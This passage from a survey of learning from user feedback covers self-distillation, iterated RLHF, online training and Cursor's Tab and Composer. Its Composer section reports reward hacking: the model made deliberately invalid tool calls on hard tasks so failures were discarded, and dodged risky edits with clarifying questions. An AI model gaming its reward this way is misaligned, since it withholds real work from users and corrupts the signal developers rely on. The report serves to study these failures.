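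Suppose, using invented numbers, that "water" had a probability of 0.40 after "YES" and a comma, but only 0.05 once the model has seen the objection. The signal is log(0.05/0.40), or about −2.1, so training makes "water" less probable at that point. If "YES" rises from 0.60 to 0.66, its signal is about +0.1. The next word, "is", might fall only from 0.90 to 0.88, a signal of −0.02, because a sentence that has already reached "water" will probably continue in the same way. The largest penalty therefore falls on "water", where the answer went beyond one word.

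The prompt describes the objection as a future message and instructs the model to use it as guidance. This wording matters because a model asked only to guess which answer came before "I said YES or NO only" would assign a higher probability to a full sentence, so the signal would reward that answer instead of penalizing it.

If the user had instead asked for 27 × 4, the message would not help answer the question about water, so the model would give nearly the same probabilities with or without it. For example, if the probability of "water" rose from 0.40 to 0.41, its signal would be only 0.02. The method therefore doesn't need a separate classifier to decide which replies contain feedback. In examples with unrelated replies, Kleine Buening and colleagues found signals close to zero, and occasionally slightly positive ones on words the model had been unsure about.

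Under idealised assumptions about the user and the model, the total signal for an answer provably equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term.

### What the self-distilled models gained

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contained about 50,000 answers followed by a user's reply. Older models had written these answers, so the data were off-policy. The table shows results on four tests. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, and the score is adjusted for length. IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, the hard prompts from Arena-Hard cover mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

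| Model | Training | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Self-distillation | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitating the logged answers | 18.9 | 73.2 | 3.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, unfiltered chats | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 62.4 |
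| Olmo3-7B after supervised fine-tuning | None | 34.3 | 80.2 | 2.4 | 23.7 |
| Olmo3-7B after supervised fine-tuning | Self-distillation | 35.2 | 80.6 | 2.4 | 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | None | 50.4 | 80.2 | 1.7 | 28.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | Self-distillation | 51.8 | 80.4 | 2.0 | 28.7 |

Qwen3-8B improved on all four tests. Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval but got worse on hard prompts. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret replies less reliably. That could explain Qwen3-4B's loss on hard prompts, but not why it had the largest gain, on AlpacaEval.

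The Olmo model already trained with DPO gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval, so replies can still help a little after preference training. These tests compare each model before and after self-distillation, so they don't show whether self-distillation would beat DPO on preference pairs from the same chats.

WildFeedback contains only chats with signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. To test whether that selection mattered, the team trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of conversations drawn at random from WildChat. The gain on AlpacaEval shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4, and the score on hard prompts fell slightly below its level before training. Unrelated replies may add little, and they take the place of useful ones in a dataset of fixed size.

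Imitating the logged answers halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains from self-distillation didn't come from copying ChatGPT. This baseline is easy to beat, though, because some of the answers came from weaker models and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

The same paper describes a model that adapts to one person as they chat. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste was reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Qwen3-8B wrote the simulated users' replies and judged the results, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did both jobs in a second set of tests. Unlike simulated users, who reliably complain about the same thing, real users may complain once, change the subject or give up.

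### How often do real users give feedback?

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which come from a site where people try out and compare models. They counted praise, rephrased requests, complaints with or without a correction, and requests for clarification. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used the same categories but labelled every user message after the opening request. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort messages from WildChat by type.

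| Source | What counted | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | A heart | About 0.1% of answers |
| Shi, Wang and colleagues | Satisfaction or dissatisfaction, identified by GPT-4 | 12.8% of WildChat chats with more than one turn |
| Jin and colleagues | Another attempt at the request, with feedback | 26.5% of WildChat user messages |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Any of their five categories, identified by hand | 77 of 223 LMSYS chats |
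| Liu and colleagues | The same five categories, identified by hand | 30 of 34 second messages in WildChat, and 85 of 86 from the fifth onwards |

The highest figures come from just 34 conversations and partly reflect selection. People who get what they want can stop, so those still writing a fifth message are more likely to be trying to fix something.

Nearly all of this feedback is negative. In Jin and colleagues' count, only 1.25% of the messages were praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used software to extract a larger dataset, which has about 15 negative examples for each positive one. They point out that users can get a better answer by correcting a model but gain nothing by thanking it.

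Software also has trouble finding the feedback. In hand-labelled chats, the model that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used flagged 134 passages, of which 58 matched the 101 that a person had marked, giving a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. They used the model to extract 173,859 examples from the full collection, and at that precision about 99,000 of them would be wrong. Some errors are debatable, since a follow-up question, for example, may not mean the first answer was incomplete. Liu and colleagues improved the prompt and used GPT-4o-mini, but the model still found only 36% of the feedback in fully labelled chats.

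Users often don't complain when a model fails, so looking for complaints misses many failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English-language WildChat conversations, and it found some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, and only 12% were plainly visible. Some users accepted a confident but false answer, and others left. Most of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no chance to complain, but even in longer conversations the user gave no overt sign of about half of the failures. The exact figures depend on an AI annotator's judgement.

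A model can't learn through self-distillation from a user who leaves the conversation. If the user believes a false answer and moves on to another topic, the signal will be close to zero or slightly positive. Replies are therefore most useful for teaching a model about mistakes that users notice and care enough to mention.

### Is the content of a complaint useful?

Praise can be misleading too. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. A method that promotes every praised answer would reinforce this compliance.

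In an earlier study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. GPT-4 preferred this model to the pretrained version 78% of the time. A model fine-tuned on randomly chosen chats was preferred 75% of the time, so most of the improvement came from learning to chat at all. Using KTO to train on complaints as well raised the rate from 78% to 79%.

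Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps more in training than just knowing that someone complained. They took 20,000 WildChat exchanges in which users had given negative feedback and used GPT-4o-mini to generate two sets of new answers, one from the original request alone and the other from the request, the old answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on each set, and also trained them with KTO on praised and criticised answers. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and on part of WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests.

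| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to the request alone | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

KTO helped Mistral, which hadn't yet been trained to chat, but did little for Vicuna, which had. Using the complaint helped on short questions and hurt on the detailed ones in WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that the WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants. A model trained to guess what users leave unsaid may follow them less closely. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, training a model to answer the first message with a vegan recipe would be a mistake for most other users.

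The poor results may be partly due to the judges. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted a single error in each of 2,000 answers, for example by swapping a name or reversing a condition. They asked two models to improve the answers with and without feedback that explained the fix. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without, while Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without. Telling the models only that something was wrong also helped both somewhat.

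A stronger model then judged the two versions of each answer. For Gemini 3 Flash, it preferred the version written without feedback 37.8% of the time and the version written with feedback 27.2% of the time. When only the version with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose that version in 54.6% of cases, and in only 34% of similar cases from real chats. The judge seems to have missed corrections that the answering model couldn't have made alone and to have favored changes in style instead.

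This weakens the case against user feedback, since Liu and colleagues also relied on automatic judges. It doesn't overturn their training results, because the 2026 experiments revised individual answers without training a model. The evidence from real chats is also weaker than the evidence from planted errors. In the real chats, the automatic check of whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with a human annotator (Cohen's kappa was 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model used to filter the real feedback classified only 47.9% of it as applying to everyone who asks the same question, and the rest as specific to what one person wanted.

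### Rewriting the answer to follow the reply

Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, tried to deal with noise and personal taste. Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction, starts with messages in which a user tries again and gives feedback. The model rewrites its earlier answer to follow the message, much like the refinements described earlier. The rewrite becomes the preferred answer in a DPO pair, and the original the rejected one. During training, the prompt also includes a summary of the user's tastes from their past chats, so the model can learn that a preference belongs to a particular kind of user.

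A reward model discards rewrites that score below the original, and a further filter removes low-quality examples. On a test based on WildChat users, training improved the score by 23.4 points with filtering and by only 2.5 without it. Much of the method's success may therefore come from the reward model, which was itself trained on preference data.

The fairest test of the replies compares training that uses them with the same training on answers rewritten from scratch, without the user's feedback. All the models started from Llama 3.1 8B. The first column shows how often an OpenAI o3 judge, imitating the user, preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original.

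| Training | WildChat users | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites guided by replies | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Using the replies added 5.7 points on the test of individual users but only 0.5 and 1.2 points on the two general benchmarks. This fits the finding that about half of feedback is personal. Ten human judges preferred answers from the model trained with replies to those from the untrained model 72.6% of the time, but they didn't compare it with the model trained on rewrites from scratch.

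Jin and colleagues also reported gains in reasoning, with the average score across four benchmarks rising from 26.5% to 31.8%. That experiment used simulated users. Their complaints relied on human labels that showed which step of a solution was wrong, and few real users could locate a mistake so reliably.

The WildChat experiment has another source of noise. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the team replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. Someone who asked ChatGPT for more detail might not have needed to ask Llama. A fixed set of old chats can't provide replies to the model's own answers, and Jin and colleagues expect much larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from such replies.

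## How are repeated rounds run, and what do they add?

People give feedback on the answers they are shown. Training then changes the policy, which produces new answers that nobody has judged. In repeated rounds, people judge these new answers too, which keeps the feedback up to date.

### Why one batch goes stale

Suppose a policy cites an invented study in one of every 10,000 answers, and a team collects comparisons of 1,000 pairs of answers. The expected number of answers with an invented study is 0.2, so the reward model's training data probably contains none. Suppose the reward model happens to score such answers one point above all others. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, the best policy for that reward multiplies their odds by about 22,000, so invented studies appear in about 69% of its answers.

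The error did no harm while these answers were rare, but it caused training to make them common. Researchers call this change in the mix of answers distribution shift. New comparisons would expose the error. If 69% of answers cite an invented study, about 43% of randomly drawn pairs contain exactly one that does, and labellers who check the citation can choose the other answer.

Standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited data from the starting policy, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The paper proposes giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy is likely to write. This saves labelling, but it couldn't help in the example if none of the 2,000 answers cited an invented study.

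Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how far a policy exploits such errors. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then used one model to train the policy and the other only to score its answers. The two models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, so part of the apparent improvement came from errors specific to that model.

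### One round, in order

1. **Sample.** The current policy writes answers to a set of prompts or to real users' requests.
2. **Collect.** People compare, score, criticise or correct the answers, or software records how users react.
3. **Update.** Developers train the policy on the feedback, often after adding it to earlier data and retraining a reward model.
4. **Test for regressions.** Developers compare the new policy with the old one on fixed tasks, including skills that the latest feedback didn't cover.
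5. **Deploy.** The new policy replaces the old one, and its answers supply the next round.

This cycle works with any kind of feedback. DAgger repeats it with corrected actions, and a dialogue study called FITS collected several kinds of feedback over two rounds. Preference training has also used repeated rounds for years.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

In 2022, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with models of up to 52 billion parameters and choose the better of two answers at each turn. Roughly every week, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and policies, and gave the crowdworkers the new policies to chat with. They called this "iterated online RLHF", although they trained a new model each time instead of continuing with the last one.

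The repeated rounds were meant to collect comparisons between very good answers, where the reward model had little data and its scores were least reliable. These comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model matched people's choices 74% of the time on answers from early models, but only 67% on answers from the later RLHF policies.

A controlled experiment tested whether the fresh data helped. One policy was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers. A second was trained on the same number, drawn equally from the early models' answers, answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and answers from later RLHF policies. The settings were otherwise identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The gain therefore didn't come from having more data, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the RLHF answers from that of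 the picked ones.

RLHF also makes a policy's answers less varied, which could leave little to compare in later rounds. The team partly avoided this by deploying several versions at once.

Repeating a round doesn't help if it asks people the wrong question. To explore bad behaviour, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke the models and choose the *more* harmful answer. As a result, after the first turn of a conversation, the data never showed what a good reply to a harmful request looked like. The policy could score well just by refusing, and had little chance to learn to explain its refusal. The team proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best answer instead.

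Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, also in weekly batches. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta trained most of them with best-of-N sampling, in which the latest model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned the next version to imitate it. Only the last stage added reinforcement learning of the kind used for InstructGPT.

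Up to V3, each version learned only from answers written by the version before it. V3 was better overall but worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. Meta says this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but gives no figures.

### How much to keep from earlier rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested what developers should carry over between rounds. They ran four rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters, using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers to judge 1,000 prompts per round. They treated this model's scores as the truth, so they could see when the policy was earning higher scores from the much smaller reward model used in training without actually improving.

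After one round, the policy's true score collapsed below zero when training pushed it too far from its starting point. By the fourth round, this no longer happened, even when the reward model was trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, so fresh data helped without any increase in volume. Pooling all four batches worked better still, partly because it gave the reward model four times as much data. Most methods gained little after the third round, and policies still exploited the reward model to some extent.

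Restarting the policy from its original version each round was the most reliable choice. When training instead continued from the latest policy, damage from an early round carried over, and the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Anthropic and Meta had both restarted the policy each round. The drawback is that each new policy has to relearn what the previous one had learned.

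### Online against offline training

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often a model generated new answers to learn from. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on either mathematics problems or chat requests. Offline training used the starting model's answers, while online training used new answers from the current model for every update. They also tested semi-online training, an intermediate method in which the model writing the answers was replaced with the current one only every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

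| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

The Math500 scores come from models trained on mathematics, and the other scores come from models trained on chat, with GPT-4o as the judge. Offline DPO improved on the untrained model, but using fresh answers added about 20 more points on AlpacaEval. The choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less than whether the answers were fresh.

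In these experiments, software checked the mathematics and a fixed reward model ranked the chat answers. No people gave feedback, so the results show the value of new answers, not of new human judgements. The semi-online results are encouraging for human feedback because people needn't keep pace with every update. But the chat models trained for up to 1,500 updates, so refreshing the answers every 10 updates would take up to 150 rounds, far more than a weekly schedule allows.

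In *CroCo* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model gained at most 1.7 points, and often nothing, from DPO training on another model's answers, while training on its own answers worked much better. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. If all the comparisons come from the starting policy, the number needed depends on how well that policy covers the good answers. In on-policy training, each update improves this coverage by making good answers more common in the next batch.

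A weak model may not write enough good answers for training on its own answers to work. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compared one round of DPO on a model's own answers with one round on a public set of answers from other models. A preference model labelled both sets. The scores are from AlpacaEval.

| Model | Before training | Other models' answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
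| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama-3 had already gone through preference training, while Zephyr had only had supervised fine-tuning. After a first round on other models' answers, Zephyr reached 33.3 when the second round used its own answers and 23.8 when it used more answers from other models. The paper concludes that a model first needs varied answers to learn broadly what people prefer, and then high-quality answers to refine what it has learned. For a weak model, developers may therefore do better to start with a fixed dataset and switch to on-policy rounds later.

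### Choosing which answers to ask about

Collecting human judgements of new answers costs more than generating the answers. Developers can reduce the amount of labelling by asking people to compare only pairs whose result would give the reward model new information.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. For each prompt, the policy generates 16 answers, which make 120 pairs. A hundred small networks, attached to the reward model and started from different random values, each predict which answer in a pair a person would choose. The software then selects the pair on which their predictions vary most for feedback.

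If half the networks give answer A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%, the person's choice provides about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. If every network gives it 50%, the choice provides no such information because their predictions are identical. For a prompt asking whether a remark about water was positive or negative, the method selected "positive" and "Neutral" for comparison. The least useful pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

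*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) instead argues for asking about near-ties, since these are the most ambiguous. But a rule based only on the average prediction would treat the two cases above alike, because the average is 50% in both. Near-ties are also hard for people. In *Llama 2*, the helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices when labellers called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% when they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Disagreement among the networks is a better guide because it can distinguish pairs the model hasn't learned to judge from pairs that really are close.

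Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, propose asking only about differences in reward that could improve the policy. By that standard, finding out which of two terrible answers is worse has little value, even when their ranking is very uncertain.

The Google DeepMind team updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The tenfold reduction came from both frequent updates and well-chosen pairs. The team also projects a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but that figure comes from extrapolating fitted curves far beyond the data.

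With frequent updates, earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. In these methods, the training signal for an answer is its predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus one half. A likely winner might get +0.3 and the loser −0.3. The team added a small positive number to both, so training slightly favours the answers the policy already writes, and the collapse disappeared.

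A simulated judge, a large reward model trained on real human feedback, made all these choices and also scored the final policies. Real labellers disagree with one another and make mistakes that don't follow the simulator's formula, so the saving could be smaller with people.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's code editor collects feedback without asking for it. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trains the model on which suggestions people accept. All the results for Tab and for Cursor's other system, Composer, are the company's own figures.

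Unwanted suggestions distract people, so the model must also learn when to show nothing. In the simplified version that Cursor describes, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion has a positive average reward only when p, its chance of acceptance, is above 0.25, so the model does best by showing only those suggestions. The average reward is 0.15 at p = 0.4 and −0.15 at p = 0.1. To set the threshold at another value t, developers can use a reward of 1 − t for accepted suggestions and −t for rejected ones. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether the model can jump to other places in the code.

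A simpler approach would leave the model unchanged and add a filter that hides suggestions unlikely to succeed. GitHub Copilot used such a filter in 2022, according to an outside analysis that Cursor cites. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changes the model itself, which represents the code in much more detail than 11 features can.

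The training method estimates how a small change to the policy would affect its average reward. This estimate is valid only if it is calculated from suggestions made by the current policy, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, people accept about as many suggestions as before, and the gain comes almost entirely from removing unwanted ones. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and people accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and people would still accept about 30, but they would reject 49 instead of 70.

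### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on whole tasks. Most of its training happens in simulated coding sessions, as Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains. A simulation can reproduce the user's computer quite accurately, but not the user. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described an additional stage that learns from real users. One cycle takes about five hours:

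1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Software turns users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all the model's parameters.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests for regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and starts again.

The tests include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's engineers. These tasks are less tidy than those in public benchmarks. The median request has only 390 characters, but the median solution changes 181 lines of code.

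The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Cursor says training on older data would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps users.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which some users get the old version and others the new one over the same period:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
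| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, though the first two are small. If 10% of users had sent a dissatisfied follow-up before, a relative fall of 3.13% would lower that to 9.7%. Cursor gives neither the underlying rates nor a margin of error.

### How Composer got around its reward

Cursor's Composer model learned to exploit gaps in its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures then didn't count against it.

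If success earned 1 and failure earned −1, an honest attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success would earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call removed the example from training, which is roughly like earning 0, so the model had an incentive to make broken calls on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If those also earned −1, the honest attempt would be better again.

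The other problem was that the share of responses with edits kept falling. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the code that the model changed, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made asking worse than attempting a difficult edit. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate. Cursor doesn't give the new formula.

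Tab's reward deliberately allows similar avoidance, since showing no suggestion earns zero. This works for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing. Someone who gives Composer a task needs it done, so avoiding the task hurts the user, which Composer's original reward didn't account for.

Cursor argues that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in simulation, because users complain when the model stops being useful. It treats each attempted hack as a bug report. But training changes the policy before anyone can review the hack, and Cursor noticed the fall in editing because it was tracking the right metric. Simulated training needs the same monitoring. While training Composer 2, Cursor saw the model start to write long passages of reasoning in code comments, or use the terminal and none of its other tools, and added rewards to discourage such behaviour.

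### Forgetting, noise and slow feedback

New feedback can erase what a model learned from old feedback, as happened with Llama 2's rhymes. Lanchantin and colleagues measured a larger loss. Online training on mathematics raised Llama 3.1's Math500 score from 47.4 to 58.7, but further training on chat alone lowered it to 33.3, well below the original score. A model trained on both at once scored 57.3.

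Mixing in earlier data therefore helps, but that data is no longer on-policy. A reward model reduces this problem because it can learn from comparisons of any age while the policy trains on newly generated answers. Composer's real-time training uses data from current sessions, and new versions are released one after another, so it relies heavily on tests to detect lost skills, and these can only catch losses in the skills they cover.

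Users' behaviour is also a noisy signal. Someone may delete good code because their plans changed, or keep bad code because they haven't noticed the fault. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer needs large batches to make progress even with on-policy data. Measuring that progress takes a lot of data too. If 10% of conversations contained a dissatisfied follow-up, an A/B test would need more than 70,000 conversations per version for a 3.13% relative fall in that rate to reach twice its standard error. A product with 1,000 conversations a day would take nearly five months to collect them. Cursor's five-hour cycle is therefore practical only for products with very heavy use.

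Longer tasks slow the feedback cycle. As of March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Cursor expected agents to start working in the background for several hours. If a task takes ten hours and a new version is released every five, the user judges the result when the version that started the task is two releases old. Cursor expected this feedback to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result instead of a single edit. Feedback on the whole task still doesn't identify which of hundreds of steps went wrong. Cursor later addressed this problem in Composer 2.5 with textual hints at the faulty step.

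## What does correcting a model during use achieve without retraining?

A user's correction can change a chatbot's next answer without retraining because the correction becomes part of the prompt. Chat software sends the model the earlier conversation with each new message, so the correction can keep affecting answers for as long as it stays in that text. Software can also save the correction and insert it into the prompts of later conversations, as commercial assistants with memory features do.

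Suppose a teacher asks for an explanation of tides, gets one written for adults and replies, "This is for ten-year-olds." The model rewrites it in simpler words. When the teacher later asks for a quiz, the model may go back to adult vocabulary. In a new conversation the next day, the correction is gone unless the software saved it. A saved note may be wrong ("User is ten years old"), left out of a prompt where it is relevant, or included where it doesn't belong, such as in a request for an email to the head teacher.

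### Revising an answer after accurate feedback

Even the first revision can fail. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how fully models use good feedback. A model attempted a problem, and if its answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback on the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini could see the correct answer, and sometimes a full solution, but was not allowed to reveal the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its prompt.

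The team compared each model's accuracy with the accuracy it would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. On AIME, a mathematics competition, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below that level. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they finished 3% to 8% below it. The content of the feedback did help. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback, compared with about 47% when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

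On multiple-choice tests, models often repeated wrong answers. With four options, a model that never repeated a wrong answer would be right by its fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet never solved. Depending on the test, it classified 63% to 100% of them as failures to use clear and accurate feedback. Making answers more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. Neither confidence in the first answer nor familiarity with the subject explained the resistance to feedback, and different models got stuck on different problems.

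Models do much better when the feedback states what a good answer must contain. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 problems in fields such as law and mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. GPT-4.1 checked every answer against its checklist. The table shows the percentage of answers that met every requirement.

| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no feedback | Fifth answer, told what it had missed |
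|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Pointing out a missed requirement nearly tells the model what to write, whereas the feedback in the AIME test withheld the answer, which probably explains part of the difference. When the feedback covered only half of the checklist, models fixed the faults it mentioned and left most of the others. A teacher who mentions only the reading level may therefore get a simpler explanation that still wrongly names the Sun as the cause.

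The best models of 2026 can almost always meet requirements that software can check, if they are shown their violations and allowed to revise. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with strict rules, such as an exact word count or a word in a fixed position. Software reported every remaining violation, and each model could revise its text up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol eventually met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, compared with 74.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B. When models failed, they often repeated an earlier draft word for word.

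Revising is partly a separate skill from writing. When revising identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B met the length rules in 76% to 85% of cases, while three other open models of similar size did so in 8% to 34%. These tasks didn't involve difficult reasoning, so they don't show whether current models would still fall short on problems like those from AIME.

### Why corrections fade as a conversation continues

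A model can follow a correction at first and lose it later, because each new answer has to combine it with everything else in the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models combine information spread across messages. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and GPT-4o-mini played the user, revealing at most one piece per message. For a mathematics problem, the first message might contain only the question, and each number would follow in a separate message.

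When an instruction was split over several messages, models performed on average 39% worse than when they received the whole instruction at once, across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Listing the same pieces in a single message preserved 95% of the performance achieved with the whole instruction, so most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several messages.

The models could still do the tasks, but less reliably. Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times. The score in a model's best runs (90th percentile) fell by 16% on average, while the gap between its best and worst runs (10th percentile) more than doubled. Models tended to answer before they had all the information, guess what was missing and then build on those guesses. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, so a correction made in the middle may get too little.

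When the simulated user restated all the requirements in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, about halfway to the 93.0 it reached with a single complete instruction. Restating everything in every message raised the score only to 65.3. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate what they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation.

The simulated users in that study added information but never changed their minds. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes on 414 tasks. In one task, the user first buys four bags and then asks about buying two instead. The table gives averages for eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

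| How the user gave the task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One message | 91.7% |
| One message that proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% |
| Several messages | 55.4% |
| Several messages, with two clarifying questions that change nothing | 51.0% |
| Several messages, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
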